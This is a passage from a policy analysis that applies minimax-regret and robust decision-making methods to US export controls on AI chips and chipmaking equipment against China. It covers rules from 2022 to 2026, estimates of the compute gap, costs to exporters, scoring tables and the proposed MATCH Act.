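A fourth approach starts from that lack of agreed probabilities. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term policy, uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, or how good they would be. Its method, robust decision making, uses a computer to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios. Analysts propose a strategy, the computer searches for scenarios in which the strategy does badly, and the analysts revise it and repeat the search.

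They measure performance by regret, with one addition to Savage's formula. For strategy *j* in future *f*, judged by value measure *m*:

regret*ₘ*(*j*, *f*) = highest performance*ₘ* of any strategy in *f* − performance*ₘ*(*j*, *f*)

The extra *m* means the same policy can have low regret for someone who cares about exports and high regret for someone who cares about military security. Lempert and colleagues call a strategy robust if its regret is small across a wide range of futures and value measures. Robust strategies are often adaptive, which means the government plans from the start to revise them as evidence comes in.

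How small a policy's regret must be for it to count as robust is a matter of judgement. If a government can accept a regret of 3, only the older-chips option is robust in the example, but at 6 the ban qualifies too. Minimax regret needs no threshold, but one cell of the table then decides the whole comparison. The RAND method also gives the government a list of the futures in which its chosen strategy does poorly, so it knows which possibilities it has decided to treat as less important.

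Lempert and colleagues bring in probabilities late in the analysis, to test how different they would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example, the conclusion changes at the two thresholds already worked out, 2/7 and 4/7. Two officials who put the chance of early arrival at 35% and 55% disagree a good deal about AI, but both estimates fall between the thresholds, so they have no reason to disagree about chip policy.

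The RAND study also describes relative regret, which divides the regret by the best payoff available in that scenario. A shortfall of $100 matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1 million. Relative regret works for sums of money but badly for scores that can be close to zero. If the best chip policy in some late scenario scored only 0.1, a policy scoring 0 would have a relative regret of 100%, just as it would if the best policy scored 8.

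Robustness does not suit every government. Lempert and colleagues mention leaders who are so unhappy with the present order that they care most about the few futures in which they could overturn it. A country convinced that it is losing the AI race might likewise pick the option with the largest possible gain. The hedge would then have little appeal, because its best result is 5, compared with 8 for the ban.

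### Why the list of options matters

The most serious objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the choice between two others. Suppose older chips are not an option, so the government must choose between the ban and free sale. A minister then proposes an export drive that would subsidize sales of the best chips everywhere, including to the rival. Its payoff is −10 if AI comes early and +5 if AI comes late.

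| Option (invented numbers) | Payoff if early | Payoff if late | Largest regret before the proposal | Largest regret after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on chip sales | +8 | −4 | 6 | 9 |
| Free sale | 0 | +2 | 8 | 8 |
| Export drive | −10 | +5 | not available | 18 |

Adding the export drive as an option raises the best late payoff from 2 to 5. The ban's late regret rises from 6 to 9. Free sale's rises from 0 to 3, so its largest regret is still its early regret of 8. The government therefore switches from the ban to free sale, although neither policy has changed and it doesn't choose the export drive, whose largest regret is 18. Comparing policies by expected value avoids this problem, because the ban beats free sale when *p* is above 3/7 with or without the drive.

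Including a hedge among the options helps, but not always. If older chips are available, their largest regret rises from 3 to 5 and they are still the best choice. But if the minister can persuade everyone that the drive would be worth +10 in the late scenario, the largest regrets become 14 for the ban, 10 for older chips, 8 for free sale and 18 for the drive, so free sale becomes the best choice.

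The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. He thought that a reasonable rule should satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding an option changes the choice only if the new option is chosen. Anderson and Zachary show that adding a suitable extra option can make any option win if it is strictly the best in at least one scenario, so companies competing for public projects could manipulate the result. An agency or a lobby could do the same in a debate about chips by getting an extreme proposal onto the list. Anderson and Zachary find that measuring each option against the median option, instead of the best one, makes this kind of manipulation harder.

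Minimax regret can rank policies in a cycle when a government compares them two at a time. For example, three policies might have payoffs of (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2) in three scenarios. The first beats the second because its largest regret is 1 and the second's is 2. The second beats the third by the same margin, and the third beats the first, so whoever sets the order of the comparisons can decide the winner.

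Anderson and Zachary prove that, with three or more options, a rule must be equivalent to expected value under some assignment of probabilities if it depends only on regrets, is continuous, never ranks a policy higher for having a larger regret, and satisfies independence. Anyone who wants to use regret without naming probabilities therefore has to accept that the comparison between two policies can depend on which other policies are on the list.

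Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, thinks this is acceptable. A decision maker wants to do well in the choice at hand, and consistency across lists that nobody faces has no value in itself. Manski also notes that Chernoff only reported a feeling about what a reasonable rule should do and never argued that minimax regret leads to worse outcomes. The export drive supports this reply. If the country could earn 5 from the drive in the late scenario, then the ban really does give up more than anyone had realised. If it could not, the drive should never have been on the list. The reply is less convincing about the comparison between the ban and free sale, since the drive raises the late regret of both policies by 3 points.

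Under minimax regret, a new option can't change the choice between the old ones if, in every scenario, some old option is at least as good. This is one of two weaker versions of independence proposed by the economist Jörg Stoye, who has shown that eight conditions on choice together lead to minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary check that the rule satisfies both versions. A decoy can therefore change the choice only if it beats every genuine option in at least one scenario, so critics of the export drive have one specific number to dispute, the +5.

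### Probabilities that the rule leaves out

Minimax regret also ignores probabilities, even when they are available. Suppose early arrival has a 90% chance. The ban then has an expected value of 6.8 and the older-chips option 4.5, but a government that follows minimax regret still sells older chips. It gives up 2.3 points on average to protect itself against the 10% chance that AI does not arrive early. Forecasters disagree widely about AI, but they have some knowledge of how likely each scenario is, and a rule that treats a 10% scenario exactly like a 90% one does not use it.

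Lempert and colleagues list related complaints that Savage himself made about minimax regret. The rule can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters, and it can be undemocratic in a group, because a view counts the same whether one person or a hundred people hold it. Savage rejected Wald's rule partly because it can lead people to ignore even extensive evidence. *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler 2015) reports that Parmigiani later found the same fault in minimax regret.

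Leaving out probabilities doesn't make the rule neutral, either. With two options and two scenarios, minimax regret always gives the same answer as expected value at even odds. Here, both favor the ban because the 8 points it gains over free sale in one scenario exceed the 6 it loses in the other. With more scenarios, the answer depends on which ones the analyst includes instead of on their probabilities. Anderson and Zachary show that when a policy has *n* continuous settings and the regrets are well behaved, no more than *n* + 1 scenarios determine the answer. For a single setting, such as how powerful an exported chip may be, at most two scenarios determine the answer, and deleting the others wouldn't change it.

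Minimax regret can pick an option that would not have the lowest expected cost under any probabilities for the scenarios. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, three options have costs of (4, 3, 3), (0, 5, 2) and (5, 0, 0) in three scenarios. These are also their regrets, because the lowest cost in each scenario is 0. Minimax regret picks the first option, whose largest regret is 4. But tossing a coin between the other two would cost 2.5, 2.5 and 1 on average, which is less than the first option costs in every scenario.

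One way to use partial knowledge is to give a range of probabilities and choose the option whose highest expected regret within that range is smallest. The expected regrets in the example are 6(1 − *p*) for the ban, 8*p* for free sale and 2 + *p* for older chips. If *p* is between 30% and 90%, the highest expected regrets are 4.2, 7.2 and 2.9, so older chips are the best choice. If the evidence narrows the range to 60–90%, they are 2.4, 7.2 and 2.9, and the government should choose the ban.

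Another approach is to weight the scenarios without treating the weights as probabilities. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) give each scenario a weight from 0, for impossible, to 1, for fully included in the analysis. The weights need not add up to 1, so an analyst can lower the weight on late arrival without raising any other. They multiply each regret by its scenario's weight and then apply minimax regret. With early arrival at 1, the ban overtakes older chips only if the weight on late arrival is below 0.5, which brings the ban's late regret of 6 below 3. Dominitz and Manski show that weighted minimax regret passes three basic tests, which weighted maximin often fails. One test is that giving more weight to a scenario never pushes the choice away from the option that is best in it. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax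 Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) combines the two approaches by putting weights on sets of probabilities.

Forecasters are so divided about AI that it makes sense to find the minimax-regret policy and then work out the range of *p* over which it also has the highest expected value. If that range covers most informed opinion, the lack of an agreed probability matters little. If it doesn't, the choice depends on a judgement about timelines, which the government should state.

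### Two working rules

A regret table should compare either rival versions of one choice or whole packages of policies. Banning chip sales, allowing them freely and allowing only older chips are rivals, because a country can have only one of these policies at a time. If a table instead compared a chip ban with faster permits for data centres, the permits would show regret wherever the ban scored higher, even though the government could have adopted both. The analyst should include only options that the government could really adopt, and should settle the list before scoring anything, which makes it harder to slip in decoys that would change the ranking.

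Separate tables for each policy family can still mislead when a government adopts several policies together. Anderson and Zachary give an example with two identical projects. Each has a regret of 3 in scenario A if it goes ahead and 4 in scenario B if it doesn't. Judged separately, each project should go ahead, because that limits its largest regret to 3. But the largest combined regret is 8 if neither goes ahead, 6 if both do and 4 if only one does, so only one should. Both projects are bets on scenario B, and their regrets in scenario A add up. Chip controls and loosened safeguards are likewise both bets on early arrival, so a government that judges them one at a time may take on more late-arrival regret than it would accept in a single package.

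The second rule is to score every payoff from −10 to +10, with having no policy scored as 0, as in the example. A score of 1 or 2 in either direction is an effect that one industry would notice. A 5 is a clear change in the country's economy or military position that lasts for years, and a 10 means the policy settles for a generation whether the country leads or follows. A point has to be worth the same in every column. The scores should also reflect how much the country fears a bad result. If leaders think a −10 is more than twice as bad as a −5, they should adjust the scores until that is no longer true, since both expected values and regrets depend on the differences between scores.

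A government can always decline to act, so every comparison should include "no policy", with a payoff of 0. The best payoff in any scenario is then at least 0, so a policy that loses in a scenario always has some regret there. Including "no policy" also gives one more reason not to rely on maximin, which would never rank a policy with even a small loss in one scenario above doing nothing.

Scores like these are rough, so it helps to know how wrong one can be before the choice changes. The older-chips option scored +5 in the early scenario, and its largest regret would stay below the ban's 6 as long as that score was above +2. An analyst who is confident that the true score lies between 3 and 7 doesn't need the exact number.

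## Estimating the payoff of controls on AI chips

A country that supplies advanced AI chips can deny them to a rival, sell it older chips on conditions, or sell to it freely. Since 2022 the United States has tried both denial and conditional sales, sometimes switching between them within months. Selling freely is what happens without controls, so it scores 0 in every scenario. Free sale had its own payoff in the invented example because the government there was promoting exports. Denial and conditional sales score above 0 if the country does better than it would under free sale, and below 0 if it does worse.

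### The rules since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes US export rules, issued the original controls on October 7, 2022. They limited both how fast a chip could calculate and how fast it could exchange data with other chips, as ICLE explains. Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, responded with the H800, a version for Chinese customers with slower connections. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) put the emphasis on calculating speed, which brought the H800 under the controls, and introduced a licence requirement for chips going to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

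The Biden administration made two more large changes before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have set up a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

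By then Nvidia was selling China the H20, a chip with far less computing power. In April 2025 the administration began to require a licence for it, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supplies it could no longer use. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese regulators were already discouraging companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold very few.

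In December 2025 President Trump approved sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power by the government's measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions. Exporters must show that the sales won't delay any American order, and shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received. A US laboratory must test the chips before they leave, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

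Unless the government raises these limits, they will become stricter every year relative to the best chips on sale. A chip qualifies only if its total processing performance, which combines calculating speed with the length of the numbers it works on, is below 21,000. The H200 scores about 15,800.

Chinese companies could still rent the chips they couldn't buy. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that firms such as Singapore-based Megaspeed built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies.

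A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to prevent buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the final customer has its headquarters in the United States. The rule also formally removed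 most of the diffusion framework.

For scoring, *denial* means enforcing the November 2026 rule and ending H200 sales. *Conditional sales* means selling on the January 2026 terms and allowing some supervised remote access. The scores include only effects from the end of 2026 onwards, because no choice made now can recover sales Nvidia has already lost.

### Why the direct gain fades

Suppose China's stock of compute doubles every year. After five years the stock is 32 times as large, so everything China owned at the start makes up only 1/32 of it, or about 3%, even if every old chip still works. Withholding the original chips would therefore leave China about 3% short five years later, as long as it could buy normally in between. In general, if the stock grows by a factor *g* each year, the share that remains from *n* years ago is:

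share = 1 ÷ *g*ⁿ

| Yearly growth in compute | Share of today's stock that existed 5 years ago | Share that existed 10 years ago |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 0.3% | under 0.01% |
| 2 times | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 times | 13% | 2% |
| 1.2 times | 40% | 16% |

At present, doubling is a cautious assumption. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's stock of AI compute had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. ABC News cites an International Energy Agency estimate that five large technology companies would increase their capital spending by 75% in 2026. Each dollar also buys more compute than it did a year earlier. Old chips wear out as well. Large cloud companies generally spread the cost of a server over five or six years in their accounts, which is a rough guide to how long they expect to use it.

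To keep a rival short of compute, a government has to deny it chips every year until transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in 2037, after about eleven years of denial, withholding chips in the first eight years will have had almost no direct effect on the outcome. Chips sold to China in 2027 would likewise do little direct harm in that case.

The table also shows a weakness in this argument. AI might arrive late because money or electricity runs short, in which case the stock of compute would grow slowly. At 20% growth a year, two-fifths of today's stock would have existed five years earlier, apart from chips that had worn out. Denial would then have a longer-lasting effect in the late scenarios than the 3% figure implies.

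### How much time the controls buy

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate that US companies have access to about 10 times as much AI compute as Chinese companies because of the controls, and that American models are about 8 months ahead. Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls.

The two figures fit together reasonably well. Effective compute combines the number of chips with how much each calculation achieves, which rises as training methods improve. If effective compute grows at the same rate in both countries, China reaches today's American level after:

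lead in months = 12 × log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Fist and colleagues say that training may be getting at least 10 times more efficient each year. If the stock of chips also doubles each year, effective compute grows 20-fold a year, and a tenfold gap gives a lead of about 9 months. Each further tenfold increase in the gap adds another 9 months, so a hundredfold gap gives only 18. The 9-month lead is close to the 8-month estimate, but the match may be partly luck, because the formula leaves out that Chinese developers also train on the answers of American models, which shortens the lead.

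Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, projects the gap under two policies. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies rent American compute through large US cloud companies, so it is a fair stand-in for conditional sales. Under the stricter policy, the United States stops smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. The leads in brackets come from the formula, assuming effective compute grows 20-fold each year.

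| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times (8 months) | 5 times (6 months) | 3 times (4 months) |
| Stricter | 12 times (10 months) | 17 times (11 months) | 5 times (6 months) |

In 2030, the stricter policy adds about five months to the American lead if China's chipmakers struggle, and about two if they do well. By then, China's own chip output affects the gap as much as American policy does. These gains are small, and their value depends on what a country could do with a few extra months at the decisive moment.

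If progress were slower, the same compute gap would give a longer lead. If effective compute grew only fourfold a year, a tenfold gap would give a lead of about 20 months. This is the best argument for denying chips in a late scenario, but it works only if the United States can still maintain a large gap in the late 2030s.

Leaks have kept the gap much smaller than it could be. Fist and colleagues estimate that the US advantage in producing AI compute is 50 to 100 times, compared with the tenfold advantage in access. On those figures, roughly 80–90% of the compute available to Chinese companies comes from American or allied supply chains. It arrives through approved sales, smuggling, cloud services, and foreign factories that make chips for companies fronting for Chinese buyers. The White House has said that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which Fist and colleagues describe as China's best current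 model, was trained on some of Nvidia's most advanced chips through a cloud service in Thailand.

Nobody has a precise figure for smuggling. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That is more than the tens of thousands that Amodei thought smugglers could manage, but far short of the millions he thought a leading developer would need. *Troubling and potentially telling* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged under questioning in Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up in China. Huang told senators on December 3 that no company can stop smuggling on its own (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

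A leaky control has a smaller benefit, but it also costs exporters less, because Nvidia still sells chips to the Southeast Asian data centres that rent them out. If the November rule works, both the benefit and the lost sales will grow.

### What lost sales cost

Nvidia's annual reports show that its sales to China, including Hong Kong, nearly tripled under the early controls, from $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023 to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025. China's share of its revenue fell from 21% to about 13% over the same period because demand elsewhere grew faster. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter assumes no revenue from data centre chips sold to China.

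The controls have hardly hurt Nvidia so far. Its quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. AI chips are in short supply, so a chip that doesn't go to China goes to another buyer. Fist and colleagues argue that every chip sold to China is one that American organisations can't use.

This would change if demand fell. An investment slump is one of the likelier causes of late arrival, and in a slump Nvidia would have spare chips and few customers to replace China. Denying China chips would then cost Nvidia revenue when it most needed the money. A government that looks only at Nvidia's recent results will underestimate this cost in the late scenarios.

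The econometric evidence on other suppliers is less reassuring. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a New York Federal Reserve study, examined American companies whose Chinese customers came under US export controls. The suppliers tended to cut ties even with Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the study found no evidence that they moved their business to the United States or friendly countries. The suppliers' combined market value fell by $130 billion relative to the market, and their profitability, employment and bank borrowing also fell. By contrast, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that ICLE quotes, found that makers of chipmaking equipment replaced lost Chinese business within a few quarters and then had some of their best years. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the Federal Reserve study covers a broad range of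 suppliers, while the equipment makers were selling during a boom.

Lost sales could also reduce research. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and development, about 10% of its revenue. If research spending stayed at that share, losing $17 billion of Chinese sales would cut it by about $1.7 billion a year. That estimate is probably too high for now, because Nvidia has more money than it can readily invest. Its board added $150 billion to its share buyback programme in September 2026. A proportional cut could be realistic for smaller chipmakers, or for Nvidia in a long slump.

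### Gains that could outlast the chips

The direct effect of selling or denying chips fades within a few years, so if transformative AI arrives late, most of the payoff has to come from longer-lasting changes.

One such change is in the software that Chinese developers use. Engineers who write for Nvidia's chips learn its programming tools, and a company with years of code for those chips is slow to switch. Huang argues that the United States benefits when the world builds its AI on American technology. In EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he warns that restrictions could give Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, a protected home market. This would be a lasting drawback of denying China chips, and it could spread beyond China if Huawei used the profits to compete in other countries.

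But selling chips doesn't guarantee dependence. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Beijing discouraged Chinese labs from buying the H200 although it was better than the domestic alternatives. If China would push for self-sufficiency whatever Washington did, denial would do less harm in the late-arrival case than Huang suggests, and free sale would bring in less revenue. All three versions of the policy would then have similar effects. The benefit of denial would also shrink, since Chinese companies would be buying fewer American chips anyway.

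Cloud access might create a more useful dependence than chip sales, because an American provider can cut off a customer at once but can't recall a chip. The threat loses force once a government uses it. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals its two most capable models, and the company withdrew them for everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality. The government later reversed the decision. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the next day and promoted it by promising that access would not stop at borders. They also report that Chinese open models rose from under 2% of usage on OpenRouter, which connects developers to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and most large companies buy elsewhere,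 so the figure probably overstates China's share of the whole market. It also doesn't measure how much of the growth came from export controls.

Chip controls could also create a military advantage that lasts after the controls stop working. Armed forces take years to collect data, train operators and change how they fight, so a force that starts late may stay behind even after it gets enough compute. But the controls may delay a country's armed forces very little, because a government with a tenth of America's compute can still give its military priority, and most military uses need far less compute than a large commercial service does.

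A temporary lead in models may do more lasting good. Fist and colleagues expect Chinese organisations to have models as capable as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, by the end of 2026. They propose using the months before then to find and repair weaknesses in important software. The repairs last whether transformative AI arrives in 2029 or 2045. But the gain depends on how well defenders use the time, and chip controls are only one reason they have it.

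### Thompson and Patel against Amodei

The dispute ICLE describes is mostly about when AI will have large effects. Amodei expects AI to bring decisive military advantages soon, so he wants to keep chips from China. Ben Thompson thinks that denying China chips encourages competitors in an industry the United States dominates. Dylan Patel partly agrees with both, and expects the restrictions to help China in the long run unless AI has large effects soon. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who appeared on the same podcast as Patel, took the forecasts of AI company leaders seriously but added a few years to account for their incentives, which gave him a date of about 2030 or slightly later.

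Thompson also argues that chip controls weaken China's incentive to avoid a war over Taiwan. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips within range of Chinese missiles. If Chinese companies rely on TSMC, a war would damage China's economy as well as America's, but controls that cut them off would leave China with less to lose. The size of this effect is very uncertain, because China has many other reasons to avoid or start such a war. The effect has more time to matter if the controls last longer, so it belongs mainly in the late columns.

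The two years since the dispute began have not settled it. AI now speeds up research inside the leading companies, as Amodei predicted, but it hasn't yet transformed the economy or the military balance. EconoTimes reports that Amodei still opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Thompson's prediction concerns the 2030s, so it is too early to test. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed during three years of controls, which suggests that denial failed. But this doesn't show how large the gap would have been without controls, and Chinese companies had access to a lot of American compute throughout. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) argues that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership without sustained investment in innovation at home.

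In an online debate about the same question, a sceptic argued that chips, like any other capital, move to wherever they earn the most, so a ban works like a tax and smuggling continues as long as it is profitable. A chip policy specialist replied that sanctions on Russian oil are evaded too, but Russia has still had to sell at $15 to $20 a barrel below the world price. Control over chips also affects how much AI a country can use, because a country with 10 times the compute can run 10 times as many AI agents even if its rival has equally good models. The specialist thought that China probably couldn't catch up in chip manufacturing before 2035 but could well do so afterwards. The sceptic accepted that export controls probably matter in the medium term, but still expected Chinese investment to overwhelm Western production if AI took off after 2035.

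By the end, both sides expected the controls to have their greatest effect before the mid-2030s and to lose much of it later, which was more agreement than their opening positions suggested. They still disagreed about whether a lead gained by then could compound, for example through AI that designs better chips. If it does, the controls could have a positive payoff even when transformative AI arrives late.

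### Scores for the three versions

Denial has three main effects: a larger compute gap, lost sales, and the combined harm from stronger Chinese chipmakers and a weaker deterrent over Taiwan. Their separate scores, on the scale from −10 to +10, add up as follows.

| Effect of denial | Early | Middle | Late and hard to copy | Late and easy to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger compute gap | +6 | +5 | +1 | 0 |
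| Lost sales | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Stronger Chinese chipmakers, weaker deterrent | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| **Total** | **+6** | **+3** | **−2** | **−4** |

These figures are judgements. In the early scenario, denying China chips makes the American lead several months longer than it would be under free sale, and those months could be decisive if AI is rapidly improving AI. They might also make no difference, so the score is 6 rather than 9. Lost sales cost almost nothing while chips are scarce. In the middle scenario, the lead is still valuable, but how much of it survives depends heavily on China's own chip output.

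In the late scenarios, the chips withheld in the 2020s no longer matter. Denial keeps one point where copying is hard, because patched software and a continuing compute gap still have some value. Where copying is easy, rivals match American advances within months, and the protected Chinese chip industry has more foreign customers to win. The lost sales score −2 in both cases, because losing the Chinese market for a decade or more would hurt one important industry but not change the course of the whole economy.

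Conditional sales produce smaller gains and losses than denial. They keep perhaps half of denial's gain in the early scenario, because China still can't buy the best chips and American firms control part of the compute it rents. In the late scenarios, exporters keep some of the revenue, provided that Beijing lets its companies buy. The ranges show how far each score could reasonably move.

| Version | Early | Middle | Late and hard to copy | Late and easy to copy |
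|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | +6 (+2 to +9) | +3 (−1 to +6) | −2 (−5 to +2) | −4 (−6 to 0) |
| Sell older chips on conditions | +3 (+1 to +5) | +2 (0 to +4) | 0 (−2 to +1) | −1 (−3 to +1) |
| Sell freely | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The range for denial in the late and hard-to-copy scenario includes positive scores because an early lead might compound, or because slow growth in compute might keep the withheld chips relevant for longer. It extends down to −5 mainly because the controls might make a war over Taiwan more likely. An analyst who thinks they raise that risk noticeably should score denial near the bottom of the range in both late scenarios. One who thinks Beijing's decision on Taiwan has little to do with chips could raise both scores by about a point.

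## Estimating the payoff of equipment controls, and how China responds

Chip denial scores badly in the late scenarios mainly because China would have time to build its own chip industry. Equipment controls are meant to slow that, although they don't stop China from buying or renting foreign chips.

### What the machines do

A factory builds a chip in dozens of layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. A lithography machine prints each layer's pattern with light, etching machines carve the pattern, and deposition machines add the next layer of material. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and can print very fine patterns in a single pass. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. A factory with only DUV machines can still print fine patterns by exposing a layer several times, but each extra pass takes time and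 can introduce defects.

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and the Netherlands has limited exports of some DUV machines since 2023, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, therefore has to make AI chips with DUV machines alone. Chipmakers label their processes in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean finer patterns. In a 2026 study of Huawei's chip plans, Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay in the 5–7 nm class until at least the end of the decade. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, plans to reach 1.4 nm by 2029 and should keep fitting about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area.

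Making HBM also requires machines that thin several memory chips, cut vertical channels through them, fill the channels with copper and stack the chips. The limits on these tools have gaps. Epoch AI lists eight steps in stacking chips, and only the tools for filling the channels are fully controlled. The American company Lam Research can't sell China its machines for cutting the channels, but Japan's Tokyo Electron can, and five of the steps face no controls. The American limits on HBM itself also belong with equipment controls, because HBM is a part that Chinese chipmakers need.

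A chip factory also needs constant maintenance. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time engineers at their customers' sites to calibrate machines and swap worn parts, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. American toolmakers are not allowed to do this work at China's advanced factories, but Dutch and Japanese companies still can, even on machines they can no longer sell there.

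### A longer lag and a longer effect

The chip policy specialist in the online debate about export controls said that denying chips affects AI systems in one to two years, because a company needs six to 12 months to buy and install the chips and another six to 18 months to develop a model with them. Denying equipment takes about five years to have an effect, since a factory has to install its machines and raise its output before any extra chips reach a data centre. Controls on HBM and chip design software probably fall in between.

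| Control | Rough lag | A change in 2025 reaches Chinese AI in | A change in early 2027 reaches it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 years | 2027 | 2029 |
| Equipment | 5 years | 2030 | 2032 |

The last column applies the specialist's lags to a later start. The sceptic in the debate replied that a control that begins to work in 2030 is irrelevant to anyone who expects the decisive events in 2029 or 2030. This objection is good in the early scenario, and it is stronger for controls that a government adopts now.

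The effect also lasts longer. A chip ban has to deny the rival every new generation of chips, whereas a ban on machines lowers the rival's output every year until it can build the machines itself. Suppose, leaving imports aside, that a control halves what China adds to its compute each year, and that the stock would otherwise double annually. Within a few years China has about half the compute it would have had, and that remains true in 2030 and in 2035. Now suppose that Chinese-made machines end the shortage in 2036 and output returns at once to its uncontrolled level. The shortfall then shrinks as new chips outnumber the old:

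shortfall after *n* years = 0.5 ÷ 2ⁿ

The effect is 25% after one year and about 6% after three. Real factories would take longer to catch up, so it would probably fade more slowly. The control would still matter if transformative AI arrived in 2037, but its direct effect would be gone by 2045.

The 2019 ban on EUV sales is the best evidence for this pattern. The specialist thought the lack of EUV machines was visibly limiting SMIC by 2023, and Epoch AI expects it to still be a limit in 2030.

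A ban on servicing could work much faster, because it affects machines that are already running.

### The MATCH Act

Servicing is the most important part of the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both US parties introduced in April 2026. Many current rules apply to particular companies and factories, and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a sponsor, calls them a patchwork that Beijing easily gets round with front companies (Senator Ricketts's office, 2026). The April version would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and write restrictions on five Chinese chip companies into law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It would also have allies refuse licences for exports to certain Chinese factories and for servicing the machines inside them (U.S. House of Representatives,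 *MATCH Act*, 2026). A June amendment refers instead to "key chokepoint" equipment and "key" factories (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to match American controls. If they didn't, Washington would apply its own controls to their companies under the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to foreign goods that depend on American technology. In theory, a toolmaker that disobeyed could face fines, lose access to American components or have its assets seized.

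The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Its supporters have since tied it to the annual defence bill, which Congress hopes to pass before the end of the year. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considers the proposal too broad and has said it may miss the defence bill, in which case Congress might not consider it until 2027. The bill was still not law on December 8.

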